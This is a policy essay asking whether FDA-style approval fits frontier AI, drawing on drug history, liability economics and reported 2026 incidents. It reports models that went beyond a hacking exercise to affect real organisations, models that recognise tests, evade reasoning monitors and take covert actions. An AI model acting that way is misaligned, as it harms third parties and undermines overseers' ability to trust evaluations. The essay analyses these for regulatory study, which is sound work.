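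The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women outside the United States took for morning sickness. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, in her first month as an FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and held up the application despite heavy pressure from the company. By 1961 reports of severe birth defects were arriving from Europe. Javorsky puts the number of children affected at 10,000 or more, and the Ada Lovelace Institute at 20,000.

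The United States had a handful of cases too, even though the FDA had not approved the drug for sale. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) traces them to a gap in the 1938 law, which let doctors try an unapproved drug on any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. The company had already handed out large quantities. The 1962 amendments closed that gap with strict rules on testing in people, including a requirement to get informed consent. They also required companies to show through controlled trials that a drug works, and companies could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected.

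Tutt and Javorsky both want Congress to give an AI agency its powers before a disaster. That would be better than waiting if legislators knew which powers the agency would need. In 1938, they could see that a basic toxicity test would have saved those lives. With AI, they would have to guess which powers would prevent harms that haven't happened yet. The break-ins of 2026 are an exception because, as in the American thalidomide cases, the harm came from tests of a product that nobody had approved for sale.

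### What is a general-purpose model for?

The FDA approves a drug for its intended use, but doctors can legally prescribe it for other uses, because the FDA regulates products and leaves most treatment decisions to doctors. This is called off-label use, and it is common, though the drug's maker generally can't promote it for unapproved uses.

In 1998, for example, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under a programme that restricted who could prescribe and receive it. Doctors also began giving it to patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and the FDA approved that use in 2006. The drug was as dangerous to a fetus as it had been in 1960, but the purpose, the patients and the precautions had changed.

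A frontier model has no such purpose for an agency to examine. The agency could accept the developer's description of what the model is for, but if that is "answering questions and helping with work", almost every use is an intended use and the approval provides little information about any particular one. The developer could instead submit a short list of uses, such as drafting text and writing code. A recruiter who used the model to rank job applicants would then be using it off-label.

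Off-label prescribing is tolerable because the decision is made by a trained doctor who owes a duty to the patient and can be sued. The recruiter may have no comparable training and owes the applicants much less. Tutt would allow penalties for using an algorithm off-label, such as using a self-driving system on other roads when the agency has approved it only for motorways. A driver could understand and follow that rule. If the same policy applied to a chatbot, millions of people would break it by accident.

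Another option is to approve products that companies build on the model. An agency could ask the maker of the retail chain's ranking software to show that the software picks good employees and treats different groups fairly. AI Now thinks the FDA's methods fit best here, because checking whether a product is safe and effective for one purpose is practical. But the intruder who broke into the logistics company used the model directly, so there would have been no product to review.

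The agency could also ignore the developer's stated purpose and test for the most dangerous ways people might use the model, such as breaking into networks or making biological weapons. This would cover the intruder, but the agency would have no specific benefit to weigh against the risks, as the FDA usually does. A reviewer of a leprosy drug can compare its dangers with the suffering of people who have leprosy. It is much harder to decide how much extra hacking to accept for a model that is also better at marking essays and explaining blood tests. An agency would probably set fixed limits instead, such as refusing any model that can carry out a certain kind of attack unless the developer adds safeguards.

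An agency could also approve a model only for particular users, as the FDA eventually did with thalidomide. It could let security firms use a model that is very good at finding software flaws before the public can. The logistics company might then get its repairs before the intruder got the model. This would work only while the developer ran the model on its own computers.

### Testing plus a veto

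Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, define approval regulation in a way that covers both drugs and AI. A company must test its product before it takes a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The regulator therefore needs the power to require tests and to refuse approval.

Many rules have only one of these features. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required some developers to report test results but gave no agency a veto over release. SB 53 doesn't include a veto either.

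The two powers reinforce each other. Because a company needs approval, it has good reason to run its tests the way the regulator wants, and seeing those tests gives the regulator a better basis for refusing. Carpenter and Ezell draw on a series of mathematical models, several by Carpenter, in which companies test more under approval regulation than they would otherwise, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence before a launch than the company does.

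Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks the odds that its new product is safe are 4 to 1. A safe product would earn it $100 million, and a harmful one would cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost sales. It gains on average from launching at any odds better than 2 to 1, so it launches without another test. But a harmful product would do $2 billion of damage in total, most of which the company would not pay for. A regulator that counted all the damage, and valued a safe product at the same $100 million, would want odds of at least 20 to 1.

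Now suppose there is a test that every safe product passes and half of harmful products fail. Each pass doubles the odds that the product is safe. If the results of separate tests are independent, the company needs three passes, which raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1. Without the regulator, it would have run no tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from tests like these, not from the regulator's decision. The benefit depends on how well the tests detect harmful products. If harmful products always passed too, the odds would stay at 4 to 1 however many tests the company ran.

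Companies also have a reason to behave well between applications. A drug company makes more money from its newest drugs than from its old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company depends on future approvals. If the FDA trusts the company, its next approval may be more likely and faster. This incentive could be even stronger in AI, where developers release new models every few months and customers soon move on from the old ones. The risk of a delayed or refused approval would also worry large developers more than most fines, which AI Now says rich technology companies often treat as a routine expense.

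The incentive is weaker for a company that doesn't expect to deal with the regulator again. A startup that plans to publish one model's weights and then sell itself to a larger firm has little to lose from annoying the regulator.

### What each proposal would copy

Tutt, a government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, copied the FDA's standard of proof most closely. His agency would leave most algorithms alone and require approval for some complex and dangerous ones. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and had satisfactory safeguards against harmful misuse. He wrote before general-purpose chatbots became popular, and most of his examples are systems built for a single task.

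This let him suggest specific endpoints, such as a rule that hiring software could not under-represent any protected group by more than 20 percent. This is essentially the 0.8 impact ratio, but Tutt would make it a condition of approval, so a company couldn't sell a tool with a ratio of 0.7.

Such a test can be demanding. His standard for self-driving cars would require the developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars would be in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even if the cars had no fatal accidents, this would take about 265 million miles of driving, or around 12 years for a fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour. An agency would probably have to accept a substitute, such as the number of near misses or the results of simulated driving, as the FDA does with shrinking tumours.

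Gary Marcus made a much shorter proposal at the 2023 Senate hearing. Carpenter and Ezell quote him as wanting a regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit", and he wanted an agency to monitor and recall products. Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, added that companies should pay for inspections such as random or periodic audits. Because his review would apply only to widespread deployment, a developer could try a model on a small group first, much as a drug company runs a phase 1 trial. But the review wouldn't cover a model that stayed inside the company, and it isn't clear what "large-scale" would mean for an open-weight model that only a few people had downloaded so far.

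The Ada Lovelace Institute based its plan on interviews with 20 experts and on the rules for Class III medical devices. Developers would tell the regulator about large training runs in advance, document their data, commission outside audits and get approval just before making a model widely available. Companies that build products for critical or high-risk uses might need a second approval. The Institute accepts that there are no agreed tests for such models yet, so at first the regulator would mostly demand openness and whatever evidence developers could produce, then tighten the requirements as it learned. That is realistic, but the first approvals would be much weaker evidence of safety than the word "approved" suggests.

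AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It is more interested in copying the FDA's ability to produce information. The law professor Amy Kapczynski, who advised on the project, has argued that people didn't know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish the analysis behind its new drug approvals, and companies must release some of their trial data. A similar rule for AI could let outside researchers check a developer's claims, and would be useful even if the agency rarely refused approval.

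AI Now also wants regulators to check whether AI systems work, as the FDA has had to do for drugs since 1962. AI policy has mostly focused on harm, but it is hard to judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. The retail chain's software might treat every group equally and still be no better at choosing staff than random selection. The FDA usually requires evidence that a drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, which companies often provide by comparing the drug with a placebo. Javorsky overstates this requirement in writing that new drugs have to be at least as good as existing treatments. An AI agency that copied the FDA wouldn't require each new model to beat its competitors.

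The Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now disagree most about whether general-purpose models should need approval at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a danger in a model may spread to thousands of products before anyone who builds on it notices. AI Now counters that it may be impossible to list a general-purpose model's harms in advance, so an agency should require documentation of the model and focus its testing on products. It suggests looking to financial regulation for ways to handle risks that spread through a whole system. AI Now is probably right about biased hiring software, because the bias depends so much on the job and the applicants. But the Ada Lovelace Institute has the better argument about hacking, since attackers won't submit a product for approval.

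Most of the AI counterparts below come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the numerical endpoints come from Tutt.

| FDA stage | What happens with a drug or device | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early contact | The company discusses its plans with the FDA | Developers report large training runs in advance |
| Permission to test in people | The company submits a trial plan and waits 30 days | No close match: developers give notice but don't wait for permission |
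| Trial phases | The company tests on more people at each phase | Experts attack the model to find faults, then a small group tries it under controlled conditions |
| Endpoints | The company and the FDA agree on what counts as success | Agreed benchmarks, such as a maximum accident rate |
| Application | The company submits its results and manufacturing details | The developer submits audits, test results and records of its training data |
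| Decision | The FDA approves or refuses, sometimes after hearing outside experts | The regulator approves or refuses wide release, with advice from experts and the public |
| Label | Doctors learn the approved use, dose and risks | A public document describes the model's intended uses, tests and risks |
| Later changes | The maker of a device follows a plan that the FDA accepted | The developer documents the changes it plans or foresees |
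| Monitoring | Companies report harms, and the FDA can withdraw approval | Companies report incidents and near misses, and must restrict or withdraw a harmful model |

The biggest gap in these proposals is that they don't require developers to get permission to test. They focus on the point of sale, although Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for some earlier work, such as a large training run. The FDA's control over trials is the part of its system most relevant to the 2026 break-ins. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to submit a plan for its hacking tests, including how it would isolate the model and who would watch it, and to wait for any objections.

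Anthropic already intended to keep its models offline and failed, so a plan alone might not have prevented its incidents, but an inspector who checked the connection might have. An AI agency could approve a year's programme of tests and inspect it without warning, because a 30-day wait before every test would be impractical for companies that test constantly. The FDA similarly doesn't require drug companies to get new permission before each dose.

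## Do the conditions that make drug approval work hold for frontier AI?

An inspector making an unannounced check of a year's programme of hacking tests has to know which models the programme covers and whether the results mean anything. With drugs, the FDA can mostly take such things for granted. Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that FDA-style approval relies on a product the regulator can define, firms it can identify, tests that measure the risk, testing and development it can observe, and the power to stop anyone who goes ahead without permission. They doubted that frontier AI met these conditions. Two years later, identifying the firms looks like a smaller problem than it did, at least within the United States, but finding tests that measure the risk looks like a bigger one.

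### When does a changed model become a new product?

Every tablet of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so it is fairly clear what needs approval, and the FDA can pool evidence from different patients. If 40 patients in different states report liver trouble, their reports all concern the same product.

Carpenter and Ezell saw problems with AI on both counts. Customers can change how dangerous a model is by fine-tuning it or by building software that lets it browse the web and run programs. An incident involving one version may therefore be poor evidence about the others.

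Suppose the company that makes the Denver retail chain's ranking software fine-tunes a model on 50,000 old job applications. This changes the weights but probably doesn't make the model any better at hacking. Someone else could use a similar amount of fine-tuning to stop the model from refusing to help with hacking. A rule that counted every change to the weights as a new product would treat both cases the same way.

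It would also miss changes that don't alter the weights. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same weights couldn't have done that without an internet connection. An agency would therefore have to approve a combination of weights, safeguards and tools.

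Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a modest update to GPT-6 Astra, but it was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can contribute to AI research. OpenAI also found that its new models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and adjusted them to refuse more. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings from OpenAI's safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An agency that approved minor updates without review would have missed both changes.

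A sensible rule would require a new review when a change might increase a dangerous ability, weaken a safeguard or give the model new access to the outside world. But often nobody can tell whether an update has done either of the first two without testing it, so the definition of the product is only as reliable as the tests. Anthropic avoids this problem in its risk reports by covering all its relevant models over a period of months. That's a reasonable way to review a company, but it comes too late to block the release of models already in use.

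### Which firms would need approval?

Drug companies are easy to find because trials are expensive, a patent requires somebody to claim the invention, and one company, the sponsor, takes responsibility for the application even if another company discovered the molecule. Sponsors also employ departments to deal with the regulator.

In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell accepted that the leading AI developers were well known, but thought that cheaper training could bring in many smaller ones without the staff to comply. They also worried that deployers make decisions that affect the risk but can't see how the developer trained the model.

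For American developers this condition holds reasonably well in 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have all signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot review, in which the first four took part, of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Developers have also begun to produce the kind of documentation a regulator would want, such as Anthropic's 186-page August risk report.

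None of the six is Chinese, but the best open-weight model comes from a Chinese company and is only about three months behind the best public closed models. The FDA's idea of a sponsor might help a little. An American cloud company that wanted to sell access to such a model could apply for approval and submit test results, although it couldn't describe training it hadn't carried out. That would cover a bank or a hospital that rents the model, but not an intruder who downloads it.

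### Known risks and harms nobody has listed

Many things could go wrong with a new drug, but FDA reviewers know where to look for most of them. The liver breaks down many drugs, so they look for liver damage. A whole field studies the damage that cancer drugs do to the heart. Reviewers can define these harms, count the cases and estimate a rate. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the argument, treats this as a separate condition, requiring that the harms can be counted and assigned probabilities.

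The economist Frank Knight described a harder situation in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. For example, everyone in the field knows that a model might guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but there is no series of past cases from which to calculate a rate. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may pose the still harder problem of harms that nobody has thought of. Testers can't design tests for these. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a fall in house prices as bad as the one that came. Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its faults, has the same bias towards what the experts have already imagined.

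The British exercise shows how a harm can move from one category to another. Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent, and a drug reviewer would recognise that as a side-effect rate. But the exercise was designed to measure hacking ability, by asking the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and not to measure the behaviour that made the news. The rate also applies only to that exercise with the safeguards off, so it should not be expected to hold when a recruiter asks a model to rank CVs.

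One reason to worry less about this is that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, as Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues. Its writers disclaim any expertise in AI but have spent years examining alarming claims about the environment. Breaking into computers is an old harm, for example, and people already know to cut a dangerous test off from the internet. An agency could do a lot of good by starting with a list of familiar harms.

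The comparison is less reassuring about the risk that a model will work against the people in charge of it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra, who works at METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She first wants much more evidence, published in enough detail that outside scientists can disagree with the evaluators.

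Even tests for well-understood abilities become less useful over time. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of a model's ability to do AI research had saturated, meaning that models did too well for the tests to measure further improvement. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* says that results can also depend on details such as whether a question is multiple-choice and the order of the options. In the same article, Anthropic warns that a model may handle a first message well and give in by the fifth.

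Drug companies agree on a trial's endpoint with the FDA beforehand. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its August report lists new versions of two of them, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the changes, but a regulator would still want to approve them before the results came in.

### Models that recognise a test

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the placebo, because expectations can affect the results. Unlike drug testers, testers of a frontier model may have to hide the test from the product itself, because a model that detects a test may behave differently.

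Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well. If a model can distinguish a test from ordinary work, training can unintentionally teach it to behave well in tests and worse elsewhere. Paul Christiano (2026) warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. He helped invent training on human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency.

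Consider a hypothetical model that does something harmful in 5 percent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and that recognises 90 percent of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 0.5 percent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around that figure without bringing it closer to 5 percent.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that models may score better partly because they have learned to spot evaluations. Recognition alone could explain the whole drop only if it suppressed about 97 percent of the covert actions, which seems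 like a lot for a model of that period. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, showed some awareness of being tested about 13 percent of the time in one set of automated tests (G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați*, relaying the Guardian). A model may also notice without mentioning it, so the true figure could be higher.

The trend would make a regulator's job harder. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model has recognised a test.

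Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation before they broke into real systems, and a model that believes nobody is at risk may be more reckless. So testers don't always know whether their results make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. More realistic tests would help, but they often require a connection to the outside world, and Anthropic has paused many of its tests with internet access because of the break-ins.

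### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report and METR's October review of it are probably the nearest things in AI to a drug company's application and a reviewer's opinion. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, was low.

The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is very different from a drug trial. It consists of eight claims, most of which give a likelihood in words. One is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, each concluding only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately good arguments can together make a strong case if they are independent. But if several of them depend on tests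 that a model can recognise, they could all be wrong together. The report lists unexpectedly common test awareness among its limitations.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

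This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. In May, METR had reached a similarly split verdict on an earlier report about automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. When summarising a staff survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

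An FDA reviewer who received an application like this would probably ask for more evidence. The low-risk judgment also rested on the models' limited abilities, so it can't be assumed to hold for the next model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

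### What can outsiders see?

The FDA knows that a trial is going on because the company needs its permission to run it. Hospitals, funders and statisticians know too. A secret drug would also be hard to sell, since insurers pay only for products they recognise. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many important trials still go unreported, but oversight of AI is far less developed. Banks are monitored even more closely than drug companies. In 2022 government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners, and regulators receive hundreds of figures from each large bank every quarter.

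In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of these agreements at length.

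| Who and where | What they examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
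| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements fall well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo can have substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

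Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unflattering (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Mowshowitz's main complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and this seems to me the most important complaint for a regulator.

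This kind of access is clearly worth having. In a study separate from the embedded arrangement, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the unreleased ones made that hard to maintain. However, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk before METR published.

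A government agency could avoid part of this problem. FDA reviewers routinely read trade secrets that the public never sees, so redactions in public documents need not limit what an AI regulator can read. An agency could also choose its own inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who inspects them and can decline to invite them back.

People with full access to a company's records can still miss a problem. Anthropic had full access to its own test records, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, still missed a break-in. After finding the missed case, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Six visitors would have to rely on similar tools, possibly including the model they were checking. The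 August risk report also disclosed a gap in the company's filters for chemical and biological requests that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### Stopping unapproved work

An illegal drug maker needs ingredients, a factory, shipping and someone to sell the product, and the authorities can intervene at each point. Some trade still escapes control, including supplements sold for their supposed health benefits and home-grown cannabis. A model's weights are a file, so they can be distributed without a factory or shipping. Carpenter and Ezell worried that small laboratories might develop models without telling anyone, and that developers might move to countries with laxer rules. They saw some hope that companies renting out computing power might notice large training runs.

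A veto over the leading American developers would be much easier to enforce because it would apply to only a handful of well-known companies. The bigger obstacle is legal power. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That lawsuit came after the alleged incidents, whereas a drug reviewer can refuse to allow the first test.

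Developers can stop themselves, but only for as long as they want to. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the break-ins. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the industry, complained that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces. Amodei also pointed out that he had argued in June for the government to have the power to block releases. Calvin would presumably respond by citing Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which he thinks would have set an enormously high bar for using that power.

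### The FDA's own experience with AI

The FDA already authorises AI in medical devices, so there is some direct evidence about whether its methods suit software. It has authorised over 1,200 such devices, most of which help doctors read medical images. By one count, about 96 percent came through the 510(k) shortcut.

Most of Carpenter and Ezell's conditions hold for a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. The maker has to declare what the program is for. The FDA can ask for its results on scans where doctors know the right answer, count the missed strokes and false alarms, and compare those figures with an older product's. The program can't recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. Frontier AI is hard to approve because it is general and has abilities that its developer didn't specifically plan, not because it is software.

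A device maker can clear a list of planned changes with the FDA in advance, known as a predetermined change control plan. This partly settles when an updated product counts as a new one. The maker must also describe how it will test each change and what results would be acceptable. For example, the maker of the stroke program might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and promise not to release the update if it missed more strokes than before.

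An AI agency could borrow this for some updates. A developer could agree in advance that any new version that was easier to trick into helping with break-ins would need a full review. Under that rule, GPT-6.2 Astra might have needed one. But while the maker of the stroke program knows what it hopes to improve and what might get worse, a developer that trains a general-purpose model further may discover a new ability only afterwards, too late to include it in the plan.

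In October 2024, Robert Califf, who then led the FDA, and two other agency officials wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI can perform differently from one hospital to the next and can get worse as patients and equipment change, so somebody should keep evaluating it where doctors use it. They cautioned that the effort this required might be beyond any existing regulatory scheme. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 hospitals each used ten AI programs and checked every one quarterly, they would carry out 40,000 evaluations a year, in medicine alone and mostly of programs that do one job.

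Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, is even harder to judge, because a chatbot for patients can produce an unlimited variety of answers. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that asked for views on generative AI and imposed no requirements. So even an agency with long experience of medical AI, and authority over a comparatively narrow set of uses, was still working out how to judge these products.

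### Regulation built some of the conditions

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval of frontier AI is impossible. Regulation itself created some of the conditions that make drug approval work. Trials are easy to observe partly because the law makes companies register a drug before testing it on people. Drugs are easy to define as a regulated product partly because statutes define them. Companies have departments that deal with regulators because they are regulated. American drug regulation began without a veto over new products, except for a vaccine licensing system begun in 1902. It took most of a century to reach its present form, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology. A poor fit between drug-style approval and frontier AI in 2024 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how well the two would fit in 2040.

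They expect regulators to learn some of what they would need to know from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting. They also don't think that countries with weak rules will necessarily weaken standards elsewhere. European drug regulators used to accept weaker evidence than the FDA did, but gradually moved towards the American standard. Many observers now consider Europe stricter than the US.

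This reply is good for some of the conditions. Congress could require developers to register their models, admit inspectors and keep records in a standard form, and could give an agency the power to refuse approval. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown that some of this is practical, under political pressure but without a legal requirement. The reply is weaker for the tests. Congress could demand evidence of safety in 1938 because chemists already knew how to test a medicine for poison. A law can make developers pay for research on how to detect a model that behaves well only when someone is watching, but it can't ensure that the research succeeds.

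The reply also depends on having time to learn from mistakes. Drug regulation advanced after disasters that killed or injured many people but left the country able to respond. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, which could justify stricter rules before regulators have had much chance to learn.

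## When is approval before release worth its cost?

An agency that has to judge models before it understands them well will approve some dangerous ones and delay or refuse some that would have done a lot of good. The first kind of mistake is much easier to see. If an approved model helps an intruder break into a logistics company, the company can complain to Congress. If the agency holds back a model that would have found the security hole first, probably nobody will ever know that the break-in was avoidable. So officials who want to stay out of trouble have a reason to be too strict.

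A government can avoid the second kind of mistake by letting developers release what they like and making them pay for any harm. Approval is worth considering only where that isn't enough.

### When lawsuits are enough

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives the standard way to choose between lawsuits and safety rules. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

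Liability leaves decisions about precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than the state does. An AI developer usually knows far more about its own model than any official. But in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell also considered the case where a regulator knows something about a risk that companies don't. Companies that underestimate a risk take too little care even if they expect to pay for the damage. That could happen with biological weapons, where governments may have secret information about which steps in making them are hardest, but it is less likely with a biased hiring tool.

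The case for approval over liability depends partly on whether an accident could do more harm than the developer can pay for. In Shavell's model, a company compares the cost of a precaution with what an accident would cost the company, which is the harm or its total assets, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the developer has $20 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit. The developer's expected cost from an accident is then $10 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer, so the developer won't take it if it costs $200 million.

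When some injurers are never sued, courts can sometimes make up for it by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if only half of injurers face a suit, doubling the award restores the incentive to take care. Larger awards wouldn't help here, because the developer has only $20 billion to pay them. Insurance wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since a company has little reason to buy cover for losses it could never have paid. A law could require developers to hold a minimum amount of money, but that would keep out startups that have safe models but too little money.

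Any large developer could pay for the logistics company's $2 million loss, but the case would be hard to bring. The company would have to find out which model the intruder used and persuade a court that the developer should pay for a crime somebody else committed. The applicants in Denver may each have lost less than a lawsuit costs. Shavell shows that when suing costs more than the harm, nobody sues, so those who could prevent the harm have no reason to, even if the precaution would cost only a hundredth as much as the harm.

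Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But lawsuits cost money only after somebody has been hurt, whereas a safety rule costs money every time it applies. That is a good reason not to require an impact assessment from every employer that uses a chatbot, but a much weaker reason not to review the models of five to ten frontier developers.

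The four conditions favour liability for moderate harms that victims can trace and safety rules for catastrophes, so they don't favour relying on either alone. In Shavell's model the regulator can't tell which companies are riskier, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. If the companies also face lawsuits, the dangerous ones have a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set it lower. This stops working if companies have so little money, or so little chance of being sued, that liability has no effect on them.

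Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a similar result with a model of AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. When tests were cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best possible outcome, even for developers that couldn't pay for all the harm they caused.

A liability rule that requires only reasonable care, as SB 1047 did, also fails to discourage developers from doing too much of a risky activity, because they owe nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Shavell gives research and development as an example of something courts find hard to include in a standard of care. A developer might isolate every hacking test properly and still run more tests than are worth the remaining risk.

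### An invented example

Shavell's safety rules cost companies money, but they don't stop anyone from selling a product while an agency makes up its mind. Approval does, and delay may be its largest cost. Ignoring the cost of the tests themselves, review before release is worthwhile when

p·s·H > m·B + (1 − p)·f·V

The left side is the harm that review is expected to prevent. The right side is the cost of delay plus the cost of refusing good models. All the numbers below are invented.

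| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a model is dangerous | 0.02 |
| s | Share of dangerous models that the review catches | 0.5 |
| H | Harm that a dangerous model would do | $100 billion |
| m | Months of delay | To be found |
| B | Benefit lost for each month of delay | $0.5 billion |
| f | Share of safe models that the agency wrongly refuses | 0, then 0.01 |
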